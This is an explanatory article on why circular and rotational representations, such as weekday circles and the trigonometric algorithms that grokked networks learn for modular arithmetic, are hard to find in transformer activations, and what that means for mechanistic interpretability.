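# Why learned circular and rotational representations are hard to find in transformer activations, and what this means for mechanistic interpretability

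## What are circular features and learned rotations?

A neural network that processes text turns each word into a long list of numbers, which it uses to predict the next word. Some of the information in these lists is cyclic, such as weekdays, months and the hours of the clock. In many trained networks, the lists for such values, treated as points in space, lie around a circle. A circular feature is a property of the input that a network represents in this way. A learned rotation is an operation, acquired in training, that moves a point around a circle by some angle, as a clock hand moves. Both are easy to miss with the usual tools of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks by studying their internal computations as well as their outputs.

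### Activations, directions and the usual tools

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers at each token position. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position.

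A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, such as the text being in French or the current word naming a weekday. Its representation can have one dimension or several. The simplest way to represent a feature is to add a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how strongly the property is present. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts this way, as directions that add together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak version, which covers some. It treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists whether it is true as an open question. Superposition is the related idea that a network stores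 more features than its vectors have dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so measuring one feature also picks up small contributions from others.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most, so that researchers can plot the activations along the first two or three. A linear probe is a linear map trained to read a chosen quantity from activations, such as the year a song came out. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained without a chosen quantity. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a large dictionary, and researchers then work out what each atom responds to. These tools describe what activations contain. To learn how the network uses that information, researchers change an activation during a run and record how the output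 changes. They either patch in a value from another run or steer, which means pushing the activation in a chosen direction.

### A circle in a plane

Suppose that a quantity z takes p values, numbered from 0 to p − 1. A network represents z as a circular feature when its activations have the form

x = c + r (cos(2πkz/p) u + sin(2πkz/p) v) + everything else

The activation x may have thousands of entries. The vectors u and v have length one, are at right angles, and span a plane. The circle lies in that plane, with centre c and radius r. The frequency k is the number of times the point goes round the circle as z covers its range, and the period, p/k, is how far z moves in one turn. "Everything else" stands for the other features active at the same time, such as the topic and grammar of the sentence.

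For the weekdays, p is 7. If Monday is 0 and the frequency is 1, each day is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees from the next. The coordinates below are measured from the centre of the circle, in units of its radius.

| Day | z | Angle | Along u | Along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
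| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Real models come fairly close to this. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured gaps of 44.3 to 59.8 degrees between the average activations of neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. The shape is less tidy outside the plane. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plotted the weekday and month loops of Mistral 7B, another open model, in three dimensions and found that they also move up and down in a direction that the usual two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

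A frequency of 2 puts successive days 102.9 degrees apart. The seven points still form a regular heptagon, but their order around it is now Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. A network can represent one quantity with circles of several frequencies, each in its own plane. A Fourier feature is the pair of directions that carries the cosine and sine at one period.

Whole numbers keep increasing, but their last digit repeats every ten. Adding a linear term to the circle represents both properties. The term is a multiple of z along a direction w outside the plane, and it turns the circle into a helix, so the point moves along w as it rotates. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a generalised helix, with one linear component and Fourier features at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, to the number representations of three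 models with six to eight billion parameters. Period 10 tracks the last digit. Period 2 tracks whether a number is even, and its circle reduces to two opposite points because the sine is zero at every whole number.

They then tested the fit by intervening in one of the models, GPT-J. They ran an addition problem with the wrong first number, patched in an activation for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The real activation raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, the fitted helix by 7.21, the leading principal components by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. For addition, the helix captures most of what the model uses. The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so GPT-J's representations of numbers probably have structure that the helix leaves out.

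### Why a circle suits a cyclic quantity

With the days of the week numbered 0 to 6 on a straight line, Monday and Sunday are at opposite ends. On the circle, Sunday and Tuesday are both 0.87 radii from Monday, while Thursday is 1.95 radii away. For dates in the year, Modell and colleagues write the distance between x and y as the smaller of |x − y| and 365 − |x − y|, which puts 31 December one day from 1 January.

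Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that text has the same symmetry, because how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this produces the circle in word-embedding models, which give each word a fixed vector, and they find the predicted shapes in large language models too. The geometry persists even after they remove every sentence in which two months occur together. They attribute this to a hidden variable behind the word statistics, which for months is presumably the time of year. A circle can therefore arise from the statistics of language even if the network never uses it for calendar arithmetic.

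If a network does do such arithmetic, the circle offers a convenient method, because adding days becomes turning by an angle. Take a point with coordinates a along u and b along v, measured from the centre. Multiplying the pair (a, b) by the matrix

```
R(θ) =  | cos θ   −sin θ |
        | sin θ    cos θ |
```

gives the new coordinates a cos θ − b sin θ and a sin θ + b cos θ, which is the old point turned through the angle θ. To add d days, set θ to 2πd/7. Three days after Saturday, for example, means a turn of 154.3 degrees from 257.1, which makes 411.4 degrees, or 51.4 after a full turn: Tuesday. The passage from Sunday to Monday needs no separate step that subtracts 7, and the same matrix adds three days to any starting day.

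### Four meanings of "circular" and "rotation"

The simplest finding is that a set of points lies on a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by clustering SAE atoms. The days lay near the corners of a heptagon, in calendar order, with no points between them.

In a continuous ring, the points between the corners must also represent meaningful intermediate values. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from its interpretability team, give the example of "midnight on Tuesday" lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues saw a sign of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" on a day shifted the activation towards the day before and "very late" shifted it towards the day after. Gupta and colleagues later used explicit clock times in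 Llama-3.1-8B and measured shifts of at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the point about as far, and steering a weekday along the circle barely changed the model's predicted hour. Their evidence favours seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle, but it covers only weekdays, so other quantities need to be tested separately.

To say that a model has learned a rotation is to make a claim about how it computes. Llama-3.1-8B has circular representations of weekdays and months, but in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that it works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 and converting 14 to February, rather than by rotation.

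Elhage and colleagues observe that one can change the coordinates of the whole residual stream by rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. If Q is the rotation, each activation x becomes Qx, and each reading matrix W becomes WQᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. The layer then receives WQᵀQx, which equals Wx, as before. The weekday circle keeps its radius and now lies in the plane of Qu and Qv, though the entries of the vector may all be different.

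R(θ) and Q are easy to confuse because both are rotation matrices. R(θ) changes the answer by turning Saturday into Tuesday, while Q changes only the axes and leaves every answer the same. Finding one kind of circular or rotational structure does not establish another. Activations can form a heptagon even if none fall between its corners and the model does the arithmetic elsewhere. Similarly, the residual stream can be rotated freely even in networks that compute nothing by rotation.

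### Multidimensional and still linear

Linear methods can read a circular feature even though a circle needs two dimensions. Apart from interference, the dot product of x − c with u gives r cos(2πz/7), and the dot product with v gives r sin(2πz/7). Together these numbers identify the day. A weighted sum of them can also pick out a single day. For example, r cos(2π(z − 2)/7) equals r on Wednesday and at most 0.62r on any other day, so a threshold between the two values detects Wednesday. However, no linear function of position in the plane gives the day number itself, which rises in equal steps from Monday to Sunday and then drops back. Recovering it requires a nonlinear step that converts the cosine and sine into an angle.

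Chris Olah explains in the notes from Anthropic that the phrase "linear representation" had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the mathematical sense the deeper one. It requires that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity act as a scaling. A circular feature can meet both requirements. Engels and colleagues found that the first principal component of their circular clusters was an intensity direction, which appeared as the radius of the circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone. They call such features nonlinear in their title only in the sense that the subspace holding them has more than one dimension. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, likewise counts curved, multidimensional shapes as compatible with the linear representation hypothesis,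 and adds that the shape determines which facts about the concept a linear projection can recover.

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducibly multidimensional if no rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude count as separable because they are treated as independent, and dog breeds with one direction each are separable because they never occur together. By this criterion, a circle is a single two-dimensional feature rather than a pair of one-dimensional ones. Its coordinates are dependent because their squares add up to a constant, so knowing the cosine leaves at most two possible values for the sine. They also occur together, since both are nonzero for most days of the week.

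Superposition makes the circle harder to read from activations in practice. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) distinguishes concepts that activations encode linearly from concepts that a linear map can recover. In the formula for x, part of "everything else" may lie in the plane of u and v, and dot products with u and v would then mix that part with the circle's coordinates.

### What it takes to find a circle

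To see a circular feature, an investigator has to find the plane it lies in. That plane isn't given by the coordinate axes, and the directions of largest variation don't reliably identify it. When Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that stated a time and a day, the first principal component mostly carried the clock time, and the weekday circle lay in the second and third. A plot of the first two components would have shown mostly clock time on one axis and only one dimension of the weekday circle on the other.

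The values must also come in the right order. Seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, even ignoring the starting point and direction. A circular probe is a pair of linear probes that a researcher trains to output cos(2πz/7) and sin(2πz/7), where z is the number assigned to each day, so the researcher must already know the period and the order. The calendar supplies both for weekdays, but a researcher has neither for a cyclic quantity that nobody has thought to look for.

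Researchers have to intervene on activations to show that the model uses the circle. If it does, moving an activation from Monday's place to Wednesday's within the plane should shift the answer to a question about the day by two days. Engels and colleagues obtained shifts of this kind in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Such a result shows that the network reads the position on the circle, but not whether it then rotates that position by an angle or converts it to a number and adds.

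## How does a trained network compute with rotations?

The clearest examples of learned rotation come from small networks trained only on modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must give the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. Adding hours on a clock face is the case p = 12, where 10 + 5 gives 3. Because the task is narrow, researchers know what the network has to compute and can test it on every possible input.

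### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The model had a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. It took the tokens a, b and an equals sign as input and produced 113 scores, or logits, one for each candidate answer c.

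The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The embedding matrix, which gives each number its initial vector, has 113 rows and 128 columns. A row looks like noise because it holds one sample from each of many waves. Nanda and colleagues applied a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each column as a sum of cosine and sine waves that complete 1 to 56 whole cycles as the input runs from 0 to 112. This changes the coordinates but loses no information. Only six of the 56 frequencies had appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each of these key frequencies puts the 113 numbers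 on a circle in its own plane.

To check that the network depended on these circles, they removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest was making the predictions slightly worse. They also found ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

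Repeating these measurements during training showed that the circles developed well before the network's accuracy on unseen pairs improved. The network built most of the algorithm between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its accuracy on those pairs stayed flat. Accuracy then rose suddenly as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised.

### The algorithm step by step

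For a key frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns a into (cos wa, sin wa) and b into (cos wb, sin wb), which are points on the same circle at angles wa and wb.

The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two points into one at the angle w(a + b), following the identities taught in school trigonometry:

```
cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
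```

Finally, the output weights score each candidate c:

```
cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)
```

This amounts to turning the point back by c's angle and checking how close it comes to angle zero. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds the scores from all five frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 lies at 70.1 degrees and 80 lies at 328.1 degrees. The angles add up to 398.2 degrees, or 38.2 after a full turn, which is where the embedding puts 17. As with the weekdays, no separate step subtracts the modulus.

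Nanda and colleagues found each part of this computation in the weights. The cosine and sine of w(a + b) explained more than 90 per cent of the variance along the ten MLP directions, and a weighted sum of the five cosines of w(a + b − c) explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. When they replaced the logits with that sum, the loss fell.

### Where the multiplication comes from

Rotating a point by a fixed angle θ is a linear operation, because the entries of the rotation matrix R(θ) are constants that a weight matrix can store. Here, however, the angle depends on the input. To rotate a's point by b's angle, the matrix entries must be cos wb and sin wb, which are activations. The network therefore has to multiply activations by one another, which layers that only take weighted sums cannot do.

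An attention head can multiply two values computed from the input, because it scales the vector it moves by an attention weight that depends on the tokens. Nanda and colleagues found two heads whose outputs approximated products of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

An MLP can produce products too, although its neurons only add up their inputs and apply a fixed nonlinear function. The algebra is simplest for a neuron that squares its input. Suppose it receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is a phase that differs from neuron to neuron. Its output includes the cross term

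```
2 cos(wa+φ) · cos(wb+φ) = cos(w(a+b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a−b))
```

The first part on the right is a wave in a + b, with the phase doubled. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found this pattern in a two-layer network with modulus 23 and 512 ReLU neurons. ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each trained neuron had a single frequency, and its output weights had twice the phase of its input weights.

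A single neuron's output also contains unwanted terms. The phases within each frequency group were spread almost evenly round the circle, so most of these terms cancel when the network adds the neurons up, an effect that He and colleagues compare to a majority vote. For squaring neurons with evenly spread phases, the algebra leaves a score proportional to

```
cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos w(a+b−c)
```

The second factor is the score from the trigonometric algorithm. The first factor reduces this score when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so the network needs other frequencies, at which a and b are closer together, to compensate.

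### Why the network needs several frequencies

One circle is enough in principle, because the right answer always scores highest, but its lead is tiny. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so the lead is about 0.0015.

Changing the frequency alone doesn't help. Since 113 is prime, it only reorders the numbers around the circle, as it did for the weekdays. At frequency 14, the closest rivals are the numbers 8 away, because 14 × 8 is 112, one step short of a full turn. They again score 0.9985.

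Adding frequencies works because the wrong answers that score close to the correct one are different for each frequency. The table gives the scores when all five of Nanda and colleagues' key frequencies have equal weight.

| Distance of candidate from right answer | Frequency 1 alone | Frequency 14 alone | Five key frequencies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.9985 | 0.71 | −1.97 |
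| 8 | 0.90 | 0.9985 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are the candidates 16 away from the correct one, so the margin is 2.41, more than 1,500 times the margin of a single circle. The network could instead multiply the single circle's scores by a very large factor, but weight decay penalizes the large weights this would require.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. Under their bound, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer modulo 113 scores more than 0.4 above every other answer, and squaring the modulus doubles the number of frequencies needed. The counts they found in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.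 The exception was networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use every available frequency, as He and colleagues' network used all eleven.

Training choices also affect how many frequencies a network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), two networks trained on addition modulo 31 both depended on a small set of leading frequencies, but one spread that dependence over more of them. The paper treats the trigonometric algorithm as the accepted account and tests it by keeping or removing frequencies, with randomly drawn frequencies for comparison.

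### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the algorithm described above "the Clock" and showed that a network can start from the same circles but use a different algorithm. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had fixed attention weights, so its heads could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. Both networks learned circular embeddings.

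The network with fixed attention used what they call the Pizza algorithm, which works with the midpoint between the two points, inside the circle:

```
midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )
```

On a clock face, 10 and 2 both lie 60 degrees from the top, so their midpoint is halfway between the centre and 12. The midpoint of 4 and 8 is halfway between the centre and 6. Both pairs add up to 12, but their midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre. For any given sum, the midpoints of all pairs lie on one line through the centre, and the region around that line forms two opposite slices of the pizza.

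To merge the opposite slices, the network needs an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can supply. The function |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. With t equal to w(a + b)/2, it doubles the half-angle and gives approximately cos w(a + b). The resulting score is

```
|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)
```

The Clock's score lacks the first factor, the length of the midpoint vector, which falls to zero when a and b are exactly opposite. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums differ.

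These formulas predict measurable differences. In the Pizza algorithm, the two embeddings enter only through their sum, so a small change to a's vector has the same effect on a logit as the same change to b's. Zhong and colleagues measure how closely these effects match and call this gradient symmetricity. Their other measure, distance irrelevance, is close to 1 when the correct answer's logit doesn't depend on a − b and close to 0 when it depends almost entirely on a − b.

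| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

"The Clock and the Pizza" also compares both formulas with the fixed-attention network's logits, keeping one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99.2 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. An investigator who had considered only the Clock might have accepted 75 per cent as a fair fit with some noise.

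As attention strength increased from one extreme to the other, networks switched from Pizza to Clock over a narrow range, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Some networks reached perfect accuracy with embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, so even training on modular addition doesn't guarantee circular embeddings.

### Are they really two algorithms?

Two later papers dispute the division between Clock and Pizza. McCracken and colleagues found that in every architecture they tested, the input to a first-layer neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both at the same frequency. They describe all the networks as approximations of a single procedure based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must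 be 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a set, and only one number belongs to both sets. In the networks, each frequency gives higher scores to a set of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every set. The description covers both Clock and Pizza because it does not specify how the network computes each set.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. They took two models trained by Zhong and colleagues, a Clock and a Pizza, and applied PCA to the inputs of all the neurons that shared a frequency. A pure Clock would produce a circle there, but both models produced a filled disc, the shape formed by summing pairs of points on a circle. Two components explained more than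 99 per cent of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result with ordinary attention as with fixed attention.

Only a network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, had activations with a different shape. These lay on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with one circle for a and another for b. The disc is a flattened torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the two shapes as members of one family.

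Their evidence undermines the idea that attention alone performs the rotation in Clock networks, since the MLP receives something close to a plain sum. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the logits and gradients still hold, because those depend on the whole network. Both sides agree on the embeddings and the final cosine scores. They disagree about how the network computes the scores from the embeddings, and about how different two computations must be to count as separate algorithms.

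### A circle hidden by its order

A Fourier transform finds a circle only if the values are in a suitable order. For addition, the ordinary order of the numbers works. For multiplication it doesn't, as the numbers 1 to 6 under multiplication modulo 7 show. Successive powers of 3, reduced modulo 7, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Placed round a circle in that order, the numbers have these angles:

| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
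|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Angle | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |

Multiplying by 3 raises the power by one, which is a turn of 60 degrees, and multiplying by 2 is a turn of 120 degrees. The product 2 × 4 is 8, or 1 modulo 7, and the angles agree because 120 and 240 degrees add up to a full turn. The power in the second row is the number's discrete logarithm. Like an ordinary logarithm, it turns multiplication into addition, here modulo 6. Joining the points in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 would produce crossing lines.

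This tangle misled researchers studying real networks. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) used the ordinary Fourier transform to analyse networks trained on modular multiplication. They found components at all frequencies instead of a sparse set like the one for addition, which made it look as though multiplication required a different and messier algorithm.

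Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 with the same architecture and settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. The embedding's Fourier spectrum was flat when the rows were in numerical order. When Nguyen sorted the rows by discrete logarithm, four frequencies stood out (2, 8, 47 and 56). The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and 1 for complete concentration, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. None of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of its Fourier energy at one frequency in numerical order, but 496 did in logarithmic order. The weights were the same in both analyses. Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes, and for 113 the mechanism appeared in about 80 per cent of training runs.

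Trying every frequency of the ordinary transform can't correct the wrong order, because each frequency orders the numbers in equal steps, such as steps of 8 at frequency 14, and successive powers of 3 are not equally spaced. He, Doshi and colleagues used the same relabelling in *Learning to grok* for a transformer that infers a modular function from examples. When they labelled the embedded numbers by discrete logarithm, the even and odd logarithms separated into two planes, with zero between them.

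Interventions show that a network can depend on a circle in discrete-logarithm order. Yudin, in *Inside the grokked manifold of mod-97 division*, trained a small transformer to divide modulo 97 and found circles in this order in the output weights and several sets of activations, but not in the embedding matrix on its own. Yudin also wrote a set of weights by hand that got all 9,216 input pairs right, which proves that the algorithm works but not that the trained network uses it. As stronger evidence, rotating the trained network's final activation along the circles by a chosen angle moved the answer by the intended number of steps 96.7 per cent of the time, including shifts halfway round. Steering in a straight line between two points succeeded about half the time and failed mainly on longer shifts, where the line cuts through the inside of the curve.

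### Matrices or cosets?

Addition modulo p and multiplication modulo a prime both form groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. The rearrangements of five objects form another group, with 120 elements, in which the order of combination matters. For example, swapping the first two objects and then rearranging the last four can give a different result from doing the same steps in reverse order.

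In mathematics, a representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrices are the rotations R(θ), with one family for each frequency. Larger groups need larger matrices. Irreducible representations are the basic ones from which all others are built.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn such matrices for any finite group. On their account, the embeddings hold the matrices for a and b, the MLP multiplies them, and the output weights compare the product with the matrix for each candidate c. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is largest when c is the right answer. In a network trained on the 120 rearrangements, they found two irreducible representations, one using 4-by-4 matrices and the other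 a single number, 1 or −1, so the embeddings had rank 17 (16 + 1) out of a possible 120. The two traces explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and agreed that the weights concentrate on particular irreducible representations, but found no sign that the network multiplies matrices. They argue that its neurons respond to cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a subgroup divides the group into. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to the third place form one coset. They say the network counts how many cosets the true answer and the candidate share.

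The five-object case shows why the logits alone cannot establish which account is correct. If the cosets have the form "object i goes to place j", two rearrangements share one coset for each object they put in the same place. The trace of the corresponding 4-by-4 matrix is the number of shared cosets minus one, so both accounts predict the same ranking of candidates. For example, two rearrangements that differ by one swap share three cosets and have a trace of 2, while identical ones share five and have a trace of 4. Stander and colleagues proved a general connection of this kind, which explains how the correlations that Chughtai and colleagues reported could arise without any matrix product.

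In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure in the same kind of network that both accounts had missed. The neurons are built from a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only permute. For the five objects, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The way the vectors move therefore reflects the matrices, and the permutation connects the matrices to cosets.

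They also set a stricter test than a good fit, which is that a correct explanation should let a program guarantee a network's accuracy faster than by trying every input. With their explanation, a program could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, three times faster than brute force. Neither earlier explanation alone gave a useful guarantee. Their own explanation is probably incomplete too, because the guarantee fell below 95 per cent for more than half the networks.

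He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that when a two-layer network with squaring neurons is trained on every pair of elements of a finite group, each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate. At least in that setting, the concentration that both sides had seen is an expected result of training. The theorem gives less support to the matrix-product reading, because each neuron's coefficients reduce to a rank-one matrix, so no single neuron carries a full representation matrix. It leaves open how best to describe what the neurons compute together.

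### How the task supplied the transform

In all these studies the researchers knew the group before they examined the network. Nanda and colleagues used the modulus to decide which waves to test for, and Nguyen used the rule of multiplication to reorder the numbers. Chughtai and colleagues could take the irreducible representations of the 120 rearrangements from textbooks. The researchers then confirmed their choices with ablations, but they could not have found them that way, because a frequency can be removed only once the numbers are in an order that gives it a meaning.

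The 112 numbers in Nguyen's task can be arranged around a circle in more than 10^180 orders, so a blind search through them is infeasible. Even with the right transform, researchers disagreed over the Clock, Pizza and coset explanations, although the networks had only one layer and the task fit in a multiplication table. Researchers studying a language model trained on ordinary text have no given modulus or table to work from.

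## Why do the network's own coordinates hide a circle?

In the small networks, researchers could reveal the circles with a transform that came from the task. A researcher studying a language model starts with the raw activation, perhaps 4,096 numbers for each token, and might plot each number against the day of the week. These plots are unlikely to reveal a circle, because a transformer's design doesn't tie features to individual coordinates of the residual stream.

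### Rotating the stream without changing the model

An orthogonal matrix Q rotates a whole space, possibly with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles. As with the weekday circle, rotating the stream by Q doesn't affect what a layer reads if each reading matrix W becomes WQᵀ. To leave the whole model unchanged, one must also rotate everything that enters the stream, so each token's initial vector e becomes Qe and each writing matrix V becomes QV. If f is the layer's nonlinear function, the updated stream x + V f(Wx) becomes

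```
Qx + QV f(WQᵀQx) = Q (x + V f(Wx))
```

Every later layer therefore also receives the old stream rotated by Q. The final matrix that produces the logits undoes the rotation, so the model gives the same output as the original model for every input.

Transformers also normalise the stream before each layer uses it, and the argument is exact only if this step treats all directions alike. RMSNorm, the usual method in recent models, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. That size depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. But most versions then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, which makes the result depend on the axes. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of all the coordinates, which depends on the axes too.

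In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) showed that these steps can be moved without changing the model's output, by folding the gains into the matrices that read the stream next and the subtraction into the matrices that write to it. They proved that any orthogonal Q then gives an equivalent network. They used this to compress models, choosing rotations that let them delete the least important coordinates. The same algebra also allows a wider stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes function-preserving maps into a space with more coordinates.

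Sweeney (2026) proved in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that when the gains are left in place, the only coordinate changes that normally preserve an RMSNorm model's function are reorderings and sign flips. Even so, coordinate 17 of one model can be the negative of coordinate 203 in another model that computes exactly the same function.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a 200-million-parameter transformer whose normalisation had a single gain for all coordinates, then applied random rotations to its weights. The rotations changed the loss by less than it varies between training runs from different random starting points. They also trained models in which every reading and writing step used its own fixed random rotation. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer doesn't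 need a shared set of axes to learn well.

For a circle, this means that the directions u and v can point anywhere. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, a typical unit vector has entries of magnitude about 1/64. Each coordinate therefore varies sinusoidally with the day of the week, with its own phase and an amplitude of about 0.02 times the circle's radius. The contributions of all the other active features are added to this signal.

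### Where the axes are special

Some parts of a transformer have a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture or the training makes special. The neurons of an MLP are the clearest case, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the rotation can't cancel as it did in the residual stream. *GaugeQuant* (2026) makes the same point about the gated MLPs of recent language models. This is why Nguyen could count the neurons that had a single frequency, a count that would make little sense for coordinates of the residual stream.

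Rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, also fix particular axes. An attention head decides how strongly one token attends to another by taking the dot product of a query vector from the first and a key vector from the second. RoPE groups the coordinates of these vectors into pairs and treats each pair as a plane. At position m in the text, it turns the vectors in plane i by the angle mθᵢ, where the designers choose the step θᵢ in advance. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the plane then contributes

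```
|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θᵢ)
```

to the dot product, where φ is the angle from the key to the query before the turn. The result depends only on how far apart the two tokens are.

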